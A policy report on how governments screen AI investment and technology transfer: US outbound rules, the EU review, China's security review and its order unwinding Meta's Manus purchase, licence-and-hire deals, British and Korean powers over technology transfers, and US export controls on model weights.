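The ban avoids that difficulty by prohibiting investment in the dentists' assistant too. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities as surely as technology transfer can. That is a strong argument for banning investment in a lab that trains large models, but a much weaker one for banning investment in a company whose only AI is a scheduling tool. Oddly, the ban would also let an American buy listed shares in a Chinese company that trains powerful models, but not put $10,000 directly into a private start-up that builds on one of them. The difference is partly defensible, because buying existing shares on an exchange gives the company no new cash.

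A flat ban is easier to apply because an outside investor can find out whether a private Chinese company sells a product with AI in it, but cannot readily check how many operations the company used in training. Officials would also avoid disputes like the one over Manus, although they would face new ones about when using AI counts as developing it.

A ban would also deprive Treasury of the information it gets from AI notices, which identify lawful deals. Treasury would then depend on tips, commercial data and its own monitoring, which found the Amidi deal but can't be relied on to find every such deal. The notice tier takes officials little work to run, at about 57 notices a year for chips and AI together. Treasury could ban investment in companies that train large models and keep the notice requirement for those that only build on other firms' models. Investors would then report future deals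 like Manus, and officials would learn which of these companies were growing into something more serious. Treasury has asked for comments on alternatives that would serve the same purpose, so the final rule may differ.

### Europe's monitoring exercise

The European Union does not ban outbound investment. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member countries, in the non-binding Recommendation 2025/63, to review their investors' deals outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. According to the Commission's announcement, the review was to last 15 months and cover current deals and those completed since 1 January 2021.

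The review is broader than the American programme. It includes venture capital, joint ventures and investments through foreign vehicles, and it is "country-neutral", according to Plesner's *European Commission calls on Member States to review outbound investments*. It therefore covers a Paris fund's stake in a San Francisco lab just as it covers a stake in a Shanghai one. The Commission wants to know where the money and know-how are going before it decides whether any destination needs a rule.

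Member countries sent progress reports in July 2025. Baker McKenzie's *EU Issues Recommendation on Outbound Investment Screening Mechanisms* (2025) dates the full reports to 30 June 2026, three months after the date in the Commission's announcement. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) expected the Commission's assessment to follow the full reports. The Commission does not appear to have published an assessment by early December 2026, and investment policy remains mainly a national responsibility, so a binding EU rule is not close.

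A European fund could therefore make the Manus investment today without breaking any EU outbound rule. Its government might ask about the deal during the review, but the recommendation gives officials no power to stop it. A country that wanted that power would have to pass its own law.

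## China's approval of foreign money and of technology leaving the country

China controls both foreign investment in its AI companies and the export of their technology. In 2026 it used its investment review to order Meta to give up Manus, an AI agent developer backed by Benchmark, although Manus had already moved to Singapore and Meta had owned it for four months.

### Four sets of rules and who runs them

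China's negative list for foreign investment sets out the industries that foreigners may not enter, or may enter only within limits. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, publishes it with the Ministry of Commerce. None of the 29 entries in the 2024 edition mentions AI, but the list still affects labs that serve the public online, because it caps foreign ownership of many commercial internet services at 50% and bars foreigners from online publishing. The similarly named Market Access Negative List applies to Chinese and foreign investors alike. Dechert notes that an April 2025 update cut that list's restricted fields from 117 to 106.

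A foreign investment in an open industry may still need a security review. An office in the NDRC runs these reviews under measures in force since January 2021. Investors must file before they gain "actual control" of a company in a sensitive field, such as important information technology, internet services or "key technologies". An investor has actual control if it holds at least half of the shares, or a smaller stake that gives it significant influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The measures contain no definition of AI that a lab could dispute, so it would have little hope of showing that its work falls outside them.

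The office can clear a deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If the deal has closed, the office can order the investor to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the position before the deal. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, explains that the investor cannot appeal to a court or a higher agency.

Companies with foreign investors also file information reports through the company registration system when they are set up, when their ownership changes and once a year. The reports name the investors and whoever ultimately controls them, and go to the Ministry of Commerce, which helps lead the security review. This means an office with power over the deal can read them, which is not true of responses to the American BE-13 survey.

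Technology exports fall under a separate catalogue, which the Ministry of Commerce issues with the Ministry of Science and Technology. It sorts technology into three groups:

- prohibited technology may not leave China;
- restricted technology needs a licence before export;
- free technology needs only registration of the contract, which is valid even without it.

An owner can export technology without selling it. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the rules also cover patent licences, technical services and transfers of trade secrets.

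| Rule | Who runs it | What sets it off | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative list | NDRC and Ministry of Commerce | Foreign investment in a listed industry | Ban, or a cap on the foreign share |
| Security review | Office in the NDRC | Foreign control of a company in a sensitive field | Clearance, conditions, prohibition or reversal |
| Information report | Ministry of Commerce and the market regulator | Foreign investment in a Chinese company | A record |
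| Export catalogue | Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology | Transfer of technology abroad | Ban, licence or contract registration |

### What the catalogue covers now, and what the draft would add

Entry 086501X of the catalogue in force, on information processing, restricts speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces, but only those "specifically designed for the Chinese language and minority-nationality languages", in Chambers' translation. It also restricts technology that recommends content to users by analysing their data. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), China added algorithms in 2020, when the United States was threatening to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business. No entry names general-purpose models or agents, so the weights a lab licensed abroad before October 2026 were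 in most cases freely exportable.

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them on AI. The proposal would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the export of the other 17. The prohibited technologies include models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive class of data, and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. The restricted ones include some chip designs and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as proposals.

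For large models, the draft restricts core technology such as weights, source code and architecture if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had passed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The parameter test will therefore matter most at first, although a lab can avoid that test by building a slightly smaller model.

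Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the ranking test applies at the time of export. A model ranked ninth today might therefore need a licence, but the same model might not need one in a few months if rivals have overtaken it.

A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. A model could be exempt if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training set and the model met other conditions, including not reproducing the data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal infer that a lab may need permission to send the weights abroad even if the data never leaves China.

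The ministry has also explained how the controls on restricted models would apply to different ways of serving foreign customers.

| What the lab does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers queries from abroad through an interface, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls |
| Runs the full model in its own data centre abroad | An export, though an automatic licence may be available |
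| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run | An export that needs a licence |

Technology already in the public domain, including published weights, would be exempt, and the ministry plans automatic licences for open-source releases.

Exporters must already register transfers of the 40 technologies before making them, and must also register transfers under way on 16 October. Registration gives officials early notice but is not a licence. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may include open releases and code that a company shares with its own foreign subsidiary. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported on 22 October that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration had taken at most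 six days.

### Manus from Beijing to Singapore to Meta

The entrepreneur Xiao Hong's company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, was established in April 2022. Its engineers built the early version of Manus, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Chambers. Xiao still held 28% of the company in early 2025. A Singapore company with a similar name was set up around 2023. Manus was released by invitation only in March 2025, and Benchmark invested that spring.

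That summer the business moved its headquarters to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the company closed its offices in China, laid off employees and re-incorporated its parent in Singapore, which allowed it to get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Chambers, relying on press reports, says most of the Chinese staff relocated instead. The difference matters because engineers who relocated took their know-how out of China, while those who were laid off may have taken it to another Chinese company. By December Manus reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

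On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

Within two weeks, on 8 January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would work with other departments to assess whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfer and cross-border acquisitions. The ministry did not say that anyone had broken them.

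In March the press reported that two of Manus's leaders could not leave China. According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal described this as guidance that officials gave them after interviews, not as a formal exit ban. The Financial Times reported that China had restricted two co-founders from leaving, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. The Ministry of Commerce said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter, and no Chinese agency appears to have confirmed the restriction.

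On 27 April the NDRC announced that the security review office had decided to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and had ordered the parties to cancel the deal, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). Morgan Lewis, in *The Manus Decision* (2026), calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the Chinese review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Manus announced on 11 August that it was separating from Meta and would soon operate independently again.

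### How Beijing reached a Singapore company

The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It did not name Meta, according to an Associated Press report published by Michigan Public (2026). It also did not specify which company, code, data or staff made up the Manus "project".

The word "project" is the best clue to the legal theory. O'Melveny, an American law firm, thinks the NDRC chose the word to show that it was looking past the corporate entity to the Chinese business behind it. Chambers reconstructs the argument in more detail. Chinese law covers investment that a foreigner makes in China "directly or indirectly". Chinese engineers built the product in Beijing, and the product and largely the same team then moved to Singapore. On this view, the move and the sale were one continuous process that gave an American company control of a Chinese project without buying shares in a Chinese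 company.

The argument has a weak point. The review measures cover purchases of a domestic enterprise's shares or assets. If Manus had moved its technology, its managers and all its operations to Singapore by the summer of 2025, it is hard to name the domestic enterprise that Meta bought in December. Officials could answer that the Beijing company still existed or still owned part of the technology, or that a company should not be able to escape review by moving abroad a few months before a sale. The published order supports neither answer, and since no court can review it, the point may never be settled.

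The NDRC may have used the security review because export law gave it a weaker case, although it has not said so. Export law seems the more natural tool, since Beijing's apparent worry was technology leaving China, but the catalogue in force had no entry that clearly covered an AI agent. If the technology was free to export, moving it to Singapore needed at most a registered contract, and failing to register one would have been a poor reason to cancel a $2 billion sale.

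The October draft would partly fill this gap. The registration duty already applies when control of "technology in China" passes abroad, and ChinaTalk argues that this codifies the Manus case. But a company's move abroad may matter more under the new rules. If a start-up transfers its code to a Singapore affiliate in June and sells the affiliate in December, the technology may no longer be in China by the time of the sale, and the June transfer would be the export. Officials would then learn of the plan six months before the sale. However, the draft would cover a company like Manus only if its agent met the technical thresholds, which it might not, since Manus built its product on other firms' models.

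Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns*. The NDRC said its decision followed laws and regulations. Neither Meta nor the NDRC has published a legal argument. Meta did not say which country's law it meant. The purchase could have been lawful in the United States and Singapore but still have needed a review in China. Meta's position under Chinese law depends on Manus no longer being a domestic business.

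Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, defended the decision in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, arguing that stopping this sale did not mean stopping AI companies from going abroad. Chambers sees the decision as a warning to founders who build a product with Chinese engineers and infrastructure and then sell it to an American technology giant. Founders may also respond by leaving China before they have built anything that a regulator could call a Chinese project.

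Meta accepted the order, although the shares it held were in a Singapore company and outside the direct reach of Chinese officials. Meta may have done so because two Manus leaders were reportedly unable to leave China, or because Chinese exporters buy a lot of its advertising. Neither company has confirmed either explanation.

### What Meta could give back

Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase, and asked them to back it up by 23 August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Other users could continue as before. Manus blamed regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world" without naming the country or the rule.

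The companies have confirmed that Manus is leaving Meta, which implies that Meta gives up its shares. They do not appear to have said who received the shares, whether the sellers repaid the price, or when Meta's staff lost access to Manus's systems. If the sale were literally cancelled, Benchmark would become a shareholder again, and the order would have replaced an American owner with an American minority investor.

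The Manus team spent 119 days inside Meta before the order and another 106 before the August announcement. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported Meta's statement that the two teams were already "deeply integrated". Manus also released new products in that time, including agents for messaging apps in February.

Meta engineers who worked on Manus during those 225 days still know what they learned about how it breaks a task into steps, chooses tools and recovers from errors. Meta can delete Manus's code, but its engineers could write something similar from memory, and nobody outside the company could easily tell. No report shows that this has happened, and the risk is an inference from the integration of the teams. It is greater for Manus than for a lab with its own large model, because much of Manus's value was in design knowledge that engineers remember.

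Beijing's order kept Meta from owning Manus but recovered very little of what had already gone abroad. Manus is still in Singapore, and its technology had left China at least five months before Meta bought the company.

### Permission to accept American money

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese regulators, including the NDRC, had told several private technology companies to reject American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. The companies included the Chinese labs Moonshot AI and StepFun, according to *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*, a Reuters summary carried by AsiaOne. Bloomberg also reported that regulators had decided ByteDance, TikTok's owner, should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission.

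The NDRC disputed Bloomberg's report. Deng, in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*, quotes NDRC spokesman Li Chao as saying that "we have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment". This does not quite contradict Bloomberg, because a company can be required to ask permission for American money without being told to refuse all foreign investment. The government does not appear to have published a rule requiring such permission since.

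An informal instruction would cover deals that the published review cannot easily reach. An American fund that buys 5% of StepFun gains no actual control, so in most cases it would not have to file. But the instruction may change little for the largest labs, because Part 850 already bars most private American investment in them. It matters more for smaller labs, where American law still allows some deals. If the limits apply to American money, as Bloomberg reported, Gulf and European investors would not need permission.

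### Offshore parents and Hong Kong listings

Many Chinese technology companies have a parent registered in the Cayman Islands, which lets them raise foreign money and list abroad. Bankers call the ones that list in Hong Kong red chips. The Manus order suggests that an offshore parent gives a company little protection from the security review if its work began in China.

Since 2023, China's securities regulator has also required companies that list abroad to file with it, wherever the parent is registered, if they mainly operate in China and have at least half of their revenue, profit or assets there. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes a further tightening of the rules on red chip structures in 2026. Hong Kong investors count as foreign for the security review, so a fund cannot avoid a filing by investing through a Hong Kong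 subsidiary.

A stock market listing makes it harder to control who buys a minority stake. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anyone with a brokerage account there can now buy its shares, so the company cannot turn away an American fund. The American exception for publicly traded securities generally permits such purchases.

### The example deal with a Chinese lab

If the state-owned fund bought its 4% stake from a lab in Beijing, its non-voting shares and observer seat would probably not amount to actual control. The fund could then close the deal without a security review, and the lab would report the new shareholder afterwards.

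If the model has more than two trillion parameters, the lab must already register the licence with the Ministry of Commerce before sending the fund's affiliate a copy of the weights. Once the revised catalogue takes effect in its present form, the lab would also need an export licence. The automatic route would not apply, because it covers a lab's own data centres abroad and this one belongs to the affiliate. The duty would be the same even if the fund bought no shares. If the affiliate instead queried the model on servers in China, the lab would be providing a service and would not need an export licence for the model.

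## Technology licences and hiring deals without a share purchase

A Chinese lab that licenses its technology to a foreign company must register the contract, or obtain an export licence if the technology is on the restricted list, even if the foreign company buys no shares. Investment screening in most other countries begins with a purchase. A licence lets its holder use technology that the owner keeps, so the holder gains no shares, votes or board seat. Officials therefore have no acquisition to review, even if the contract sends the lab's best model abroad.

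### What a model licence can transfer

Model licences vary a great deal in how much capability they transfer, and the table ranks common terms from least to most. The last column matters most to a government that may change its mind about the customer.

| Contract term | What the customer can do | What it still has when the contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Query the model on the developer's machines | Saved answers, which it could use for distillation |
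| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Adapt the hosted model to its own data | Saved answers and its own training examples |
| Copy of the weights | Run the model anywhere, and in practice alter it | That version of the model |
| Source code and training methods as well | Train successors, given enough chips and data | The model and the means of making another |
| Engineering support as well | Learn from the lab's staff | Employees with new skills |

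The value of a fine-tuning right depends on who holds the weights. A customer with its own copy is already technically able to fine-tune the model, so the right only makes doing so lawful. A customer using a hosted model can fine-tune it only as far as the developer's software allows.

The ranking also depends on the recipient being rich. A company with a modest data centre can use a copy of the weights at once, but may never be able to afford the training run that the source code describes. Support can range from a help desk to six months of joint work on a new model, and only the joint work belongs at the bottom of the table.

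Hosted access is the only form of licence that a government can largely undo. Mondaq's July 2026 law-firm article *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* points out that the developers of the leading American models, and increasingly the US government, can cut off access to them, whereas anyone can download the leading Chinese models and run them anywhere.

### The clause Congress dropped

In November 2017 Senator John Cornyn and nine co-sponsors from both parties introduced a bill to reform CFIUS. One clause, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017), would have let CFIUS review the contribution of "both intellectual property and associated support" by an American critical technology company to a foreign person. The clause covered any arrangement, such as a joint venture, except an ordinary customer relationship. CFIUS could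 have exempted transfers to countries that met criteria such as having a defence treaty with the United States, and transfers that other laws already dealt with adequately.

The bill would have let CFIUS identify critical technologies by regulation, including emerging ones that were not on any export list, so the committee could have named AI models itself. The clause also applied to companies rather than technologies, so once a company made one critical technology, a transfer of its other intellectual property could fall under review too. But the clause covered only transfers that included support, so a lab that handed over only its model weights might have avoided review.

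Treasury backed the bill. Heath Tarbert told the Senate Banking Committee in January 2018 that some parties were moving critical technology and related expertise to offshore joint ventures, beyond CFIUS's reach (*Testimony of the Honorable Heath P. Tarbert*). He said CFIUS would step in only where existing laws could not resolve the risk. Cornyn likewise argued that the new power would complement export controls rather than duplicate them, according to Covington's *CFIUS Developments* (2018).

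IBM supported much of the bill but opposed this clause. In *CFIUS Reform*, its vice president for government affairs, Padilla (2018), predicted that the committee's caseload would rise from about 250 a year to thousands or even tens of thousands. One of his examples was a server sold with technical support to a bank in Singapore. The bill's sponsors could answer that the bank was an ordinary customer, but the bill did not define that term. His example of trademark licences was weaker, because most of them come without the technical support that would bring them under the clause.

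Padilla also argued that controls work best when allies share them. Three-quarters of the world's research and development spending in 2017 was outside the United States, so a purely American restriction could shift sales to foreign competitors. He wanted Congress to make BIS use its existing power to control a new technology immediately while it sought agreement from allies.

A congressional committee removed the clause in 2018 after opposition from companies including General Electric and IBM, according to Mondaq's *Revised CFIUS Bill Receives Unanimous Approval in House and Senate Committees*. ML Strategies, a lobbying firm, says the final law gave CFIUS no power over contributions of intellectual property.

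Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes the consensus from the hearings that the clause would have controlled both too much and too little. Many harmless joint ventures would have needed review, but a company could have sold the same technology in a simple transaction without review. A control on the technology itself would apply whatever the form of the deal. The second objection is strong, but such a control has no effect until someone puts the technology on a list.

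### What the export lists have added since 2018

Congress gave that job to BIS in section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which became law together with the CFIUS reform in August 2018. The section requires several departments to keep identifying "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security. Before imposing a control, officials must consider whether comparable technology is being developed abroad, how the control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. They must also invite public comment and propose the control to the international groups that coordinate export restrictions.

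By early December 2026, BIS had counted 46 controls made under the section through those groups, according to its *Emerging Technology Division*. None covers an AI model. Twenty-four cover precursor chemicals, four cover marine toxins, and the others include controls on sub-orbital craft, software for designing certain advanced chips and, most recently, machines that synthesise peptides.

BIS came closest with the one control it imposed alone, on software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and other geospatial imagery. It introduced the control in January 2020 and renewed it twice. It also asked the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on arms and goods with military uses, to adopt the control, but the group did not agree to do so. The control expired in January 2023.

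In September 2024 BIS imposed worldwide controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment without waiting for the international groups. It said these matched controls that several partner countries had already adopted, and committed to seeking wider agreement. The system can therefore move faster when a few allies agree, but it has not produced an AI entry that way either.

The White House's August 2026 science strategy includes "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy" in its list of 14 critical and emerging technology fields, but the list creates no licensing duty. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, has noted concern about how quickly BIS can identify and control such technologies.

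The foreign availability test makes a control on models harder to justify each time a Chinese lab publishes a strong model. BIS has other powers over models, including letters to individual companies (see the section on model weights). But in eight years, the process that Congress adopted instead of the 2017 clause has not covered the licensing of a general-purpose model.

### Britain's power over assets

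Britain took the opposite approach and gave ministers power over the licence itself. The National Security and Investment Act covers assets as well as companies. Assets include ideas, information and techniques of economic value, such as source code, algorithms and software. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that allows them to use it, or to use it more than before. A non-exclusive licence can meet that test, and the Act sets no minimum price.

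The government used the power in July 2022 against the University of Manchester, which had agreed to license a vision-sensing technology, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The Chinese company could have used it to develop, manufacture and sell products. The business department treated the licence as a "trigger event" and prevented the transfer (BEIS, *Publication of notice of final order*, 2022). It reasoned that the technology had civil and military uses, that it could help build defence capabilities, and that the risk would arise when the intellectual property reached the company.

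This was the first deal that the government blocked under the Act. The parties had no duty to notify the government, because that duty covers purchases of companies, but they did so voluntarily, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022). Without that notice, officials would have had to find the contract themselves.

Six months later the government changed the order. BEIS's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023) says the new version clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees and allowed it to share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agreed. Presumably the first order had left the university unsure what its own researchers could do with their work. An order about intellectual property also affects researchers, because much of the technology consists of what they know.

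The British power is at least as broad as the clause that alarmed IBM. Read literally, it covers almost any business software licence. Yet it has not produced tens of thousands of filings, because nobody has to report an asset deal and the government's policy is to call in such deals only rarely. This suggests that Padilla's forecast was too high for a system in which most filing is voluntary, though the British economy is much smaller and American companies license far more technology. The drawback is that ministers depend on the parties choosing to report their deals.

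### South Korea's list of national core technology

South Korean law also applies to the transfer itself, but it covers technologies that the government has listed. The Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology lets the industry minister designate "national core technology", whose loss abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. Its holder cannot sell, license or otherwise transfer it to a foreign company without going through the ministry.

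The procedure depends on who paid for the research. If the state funded the technology's development, the holder needs the minister's approval before exporting it. If the holder developed it with private money, it must report the export beforehand, and the minister can order it to stop if the export threatens national security. This makes the report much closer to an approval than to the filings that many countries collect after a deal. Separate provisions apply the same distinction to foreign takeovers of companies that hold listed technology.

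After the ministry's 2024 amendment, the list covers 76 technologies in 13 fields, including semiconductors, displays, shipbuilding, biotechnology and robots. AI models are not on it, though a chip designed to run AI could fall under a semiconductor entry.

The ministry can add a technology to the list by public notice, without new legislation, so a lab would have to check the current notice before each deal. In 2021 the ministry added driver chips for a type of display while Magnachip, which made them, was trying to sell itself to a Chinese private equity firm, and the sale then needed Korean approval. A company unsure whether its technology is listed can ask the ministry for a ruling.

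The Korean system gives companies more certainty and officials earlier notice than the British one does. Its weakness, also seen with section 1758 in America, is that it helps only when the technology is on the list, and the Korean list has so far followed the country's manufacturing strengths.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

A buyer that wants a developer's engineers as well as its technology can combine a licence with job offers to many of its staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the American AI start-up Inflection, along with most of its staff. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, most of it for the licence. Inflection remained a separate legal entity with the same name and shareholders, and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

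When a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its team without buying shares, lawyers and investors call it a licence-and-hire deal, or an "acquihire" if the licence matters little. Google made similar deals with Character.AI in 2024 and Windsurf in 2025. The start-up's investors get money back from the licence fee, and the buyer gets the team within days instead of waiting for a merger review.

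The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) nevertheless examined the Microsoft deal as a merger. British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise means the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so it need not be a company. The CMA reasoned that Inflection's team, together with its know-how and the licence that let it continue its work, counted as an enterprise, and that by acquiring them together Microsoft had in substance taken over Inflection's capacity to develop models and chatbots.

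In September 2024 the CMA found that it had jurisdiction over the Inflection deal, then cleared it because Inflection's chatbot was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter. The German competition authority agreed that year that such a deal could be a merger, but it had no power over this one because Inflection did little business in Germany.

A security regulator could use the same reasoning. CFIUS's regulations already cover a foreign purchase of assets if those assets amount to an American business. If a Gulf company hired 60 of a lab's 70 engineers and licensed its model, CFIUS could argue that the company now controlled the lab's business, regardless of who owned the shares. The argument would be useful because CFIUS can review a change of control over any American business, even one with no critical technology.

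The parties would reply that employees are free to change jobs, that nobody can own a workforce, and that the lab kept its technology and could hire again. That reply gets stronger as the buyer takes fewer people. Hiring 60 of a lab's 70 employees looks like a takeover, but the best six may have most of the important knowledge, and a court would not call six resignations a purchase. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has tried the argument.

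British officials would not need to stretch the law so far, because the licence alone triggers their power over assets. They would have difficulty with a deal that included no licence. A foreign company that only hires the engineers acquires no legal right to use an asset, so a government has little to review. The lab can sue a former employee who takes files or discloses trade secrets. Export controls could apply to what the engineers reveal if the technology were on a control list. Otherwise a state has to restrict the people themselves, as Chinese officials reportedly did with two of Manus's leaders, and few democracies would accept that for someone changing jobs.

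### American products built on Chinese models

Technology also moves from Chinese labs to American companies, often without negotiation. A company can download an open model's weights and accept the attached licence. Cursor, a coding tool made by the American company Anysphere, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. In August 2026, SpaceX bought Anysphere at a valuation of $60 billion.

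When an American company licenses a Chinese AI model, the Chinese developer acquires no stake in the company, so CFIUS has no deal to review. The American company makes no investment in China either, and a plain licence fee falls outside the US outbound rules. The developer may not receive any data. *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. Airbnb says its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it runs the few Chinese ones through American service providers that keep data separate.

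American lawmakers worry more about dependence. Two House committees investigated the use of Chinese models by Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and published a report in November 2026. The committees concluded that Beijing wants to turn its technical gains into "global market share and long-term dependence", according to Mint. They recommended banning Chinese models from federal information systems and from work on federal contracts. An October order had already removed DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies.

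The same report says companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best available. It found no competitive American open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, and recommended a national programme to create one.

The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three unnamed people cited in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times. The report describes the aim as discouraging Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. When it was published in November, it was unclear whether the idea had support within the administration or would go through formal rulemaking. Companies have no duty to comply while the plan is under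 discussion.

A disclosure rule would need to define a Chinese model, which would be hard in cases like Composer 2. Anysphere made it by further training Moonshot's weights, so it is partly American. A bank whose programmers use Cursor may not know which model Cursor is using, and could report accurately only if its suppliers also had a duty to disclose. Moonshot has tried to secure disclosure privately, by publishing Kimi K2, from which K2.5 descends, under a licence that requires very large commercial products to display the model's name.

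It is doubtful that publicity would change behaviour while the alternatives to Chinese models cost more. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, were Chinese, though its customers are probably more sensitive to price than most companies. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Scrutiny may have prompted this, but The Standard notes that Cursor is also working with its new owner on the Grok models, so it now has another reason to switch.

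A list of company names on websites would do little to protect users. Agencies and customers would learn more from a statement of which model runs a product, who hosts it and who can see the data, whatever country the model came from.

### The example deal's licence in three countries

Suppose the state-owned fund buys no shares and gives up its observer seat, but its affiliate still pays for a licence and installs a copy of the weights in its own data centre in the fund's home country.

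| The lab's country | Power over the licence itself | Must the parties file first? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None for CFIUS; export controls only if the model needs a licence | Not with CFIUS |
| Britain | Yes, the licence is a trigger event | No, but ministers can call it in |
| South Korea | Yes, if the model is national core technology | Yes if listed; no AI model was on the 2024 list |

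In the United States the affiliate has acquired no part of a business, so CFIUS has no transaction to review. Even the dropped clause might not have brought the deal under review. CFIUS would have had to list some technology that the lab made, and then show that the lab provided support along with the weights. The lab's lawyers could have left support out of the contract, and a capable affiliate might not have needed it.

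In Britain the affiliate gains a right to use software, which is enough for ministers to review the licence and block it or attach conditions. They could forbid the affiliate to let its data-centre tenants use the model, for example, or require the lab to host the model itself. The lab does not have to notify ministers of the licence. If nobody does, they can act up to five years after the deal, but only within six months of learning of it. Once the lab has sent the weights, acting late can affect only future versions and support. A British lab that wants certainty would notify before sending anything, as Manchester did.

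In South Korea, the lab could send the weights without approval or a report under the industrial technology law, as long as nothing on the ministry's list covers them. If the ministry added large models to the list, the procedure would depend on the lab's funding. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national AI models with public help, including computing power. A lab in that programme would probably need approval, while one that had used only private money would have to report the export in advance.

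## Model weights and foreign users of hosted models

Export controls are the main power the US government has left when an American lab licenses its model abroad without selling shares. As of early December 2026, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain no general control on AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote one in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead sent a private letter that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models.

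### When a model becomes an export

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that technology means information required to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights fit this definition reasonably well, because nobody can run the model without them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls.

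Exporters can send most items abroad without a licence. They need one mainly when BIS has put the item on the Commerce Control List for that destination, when they know of a forbidden use or user, or when BIS has sent them an is-informed letter.

A lab exports its weights when it copies them to a server in another country, but it can also export without sending anything abroad. Under the deemed export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. If a lab needed a licence to send its weights to India, it would also need one before an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could handle them, but not once she became a permanent resident.

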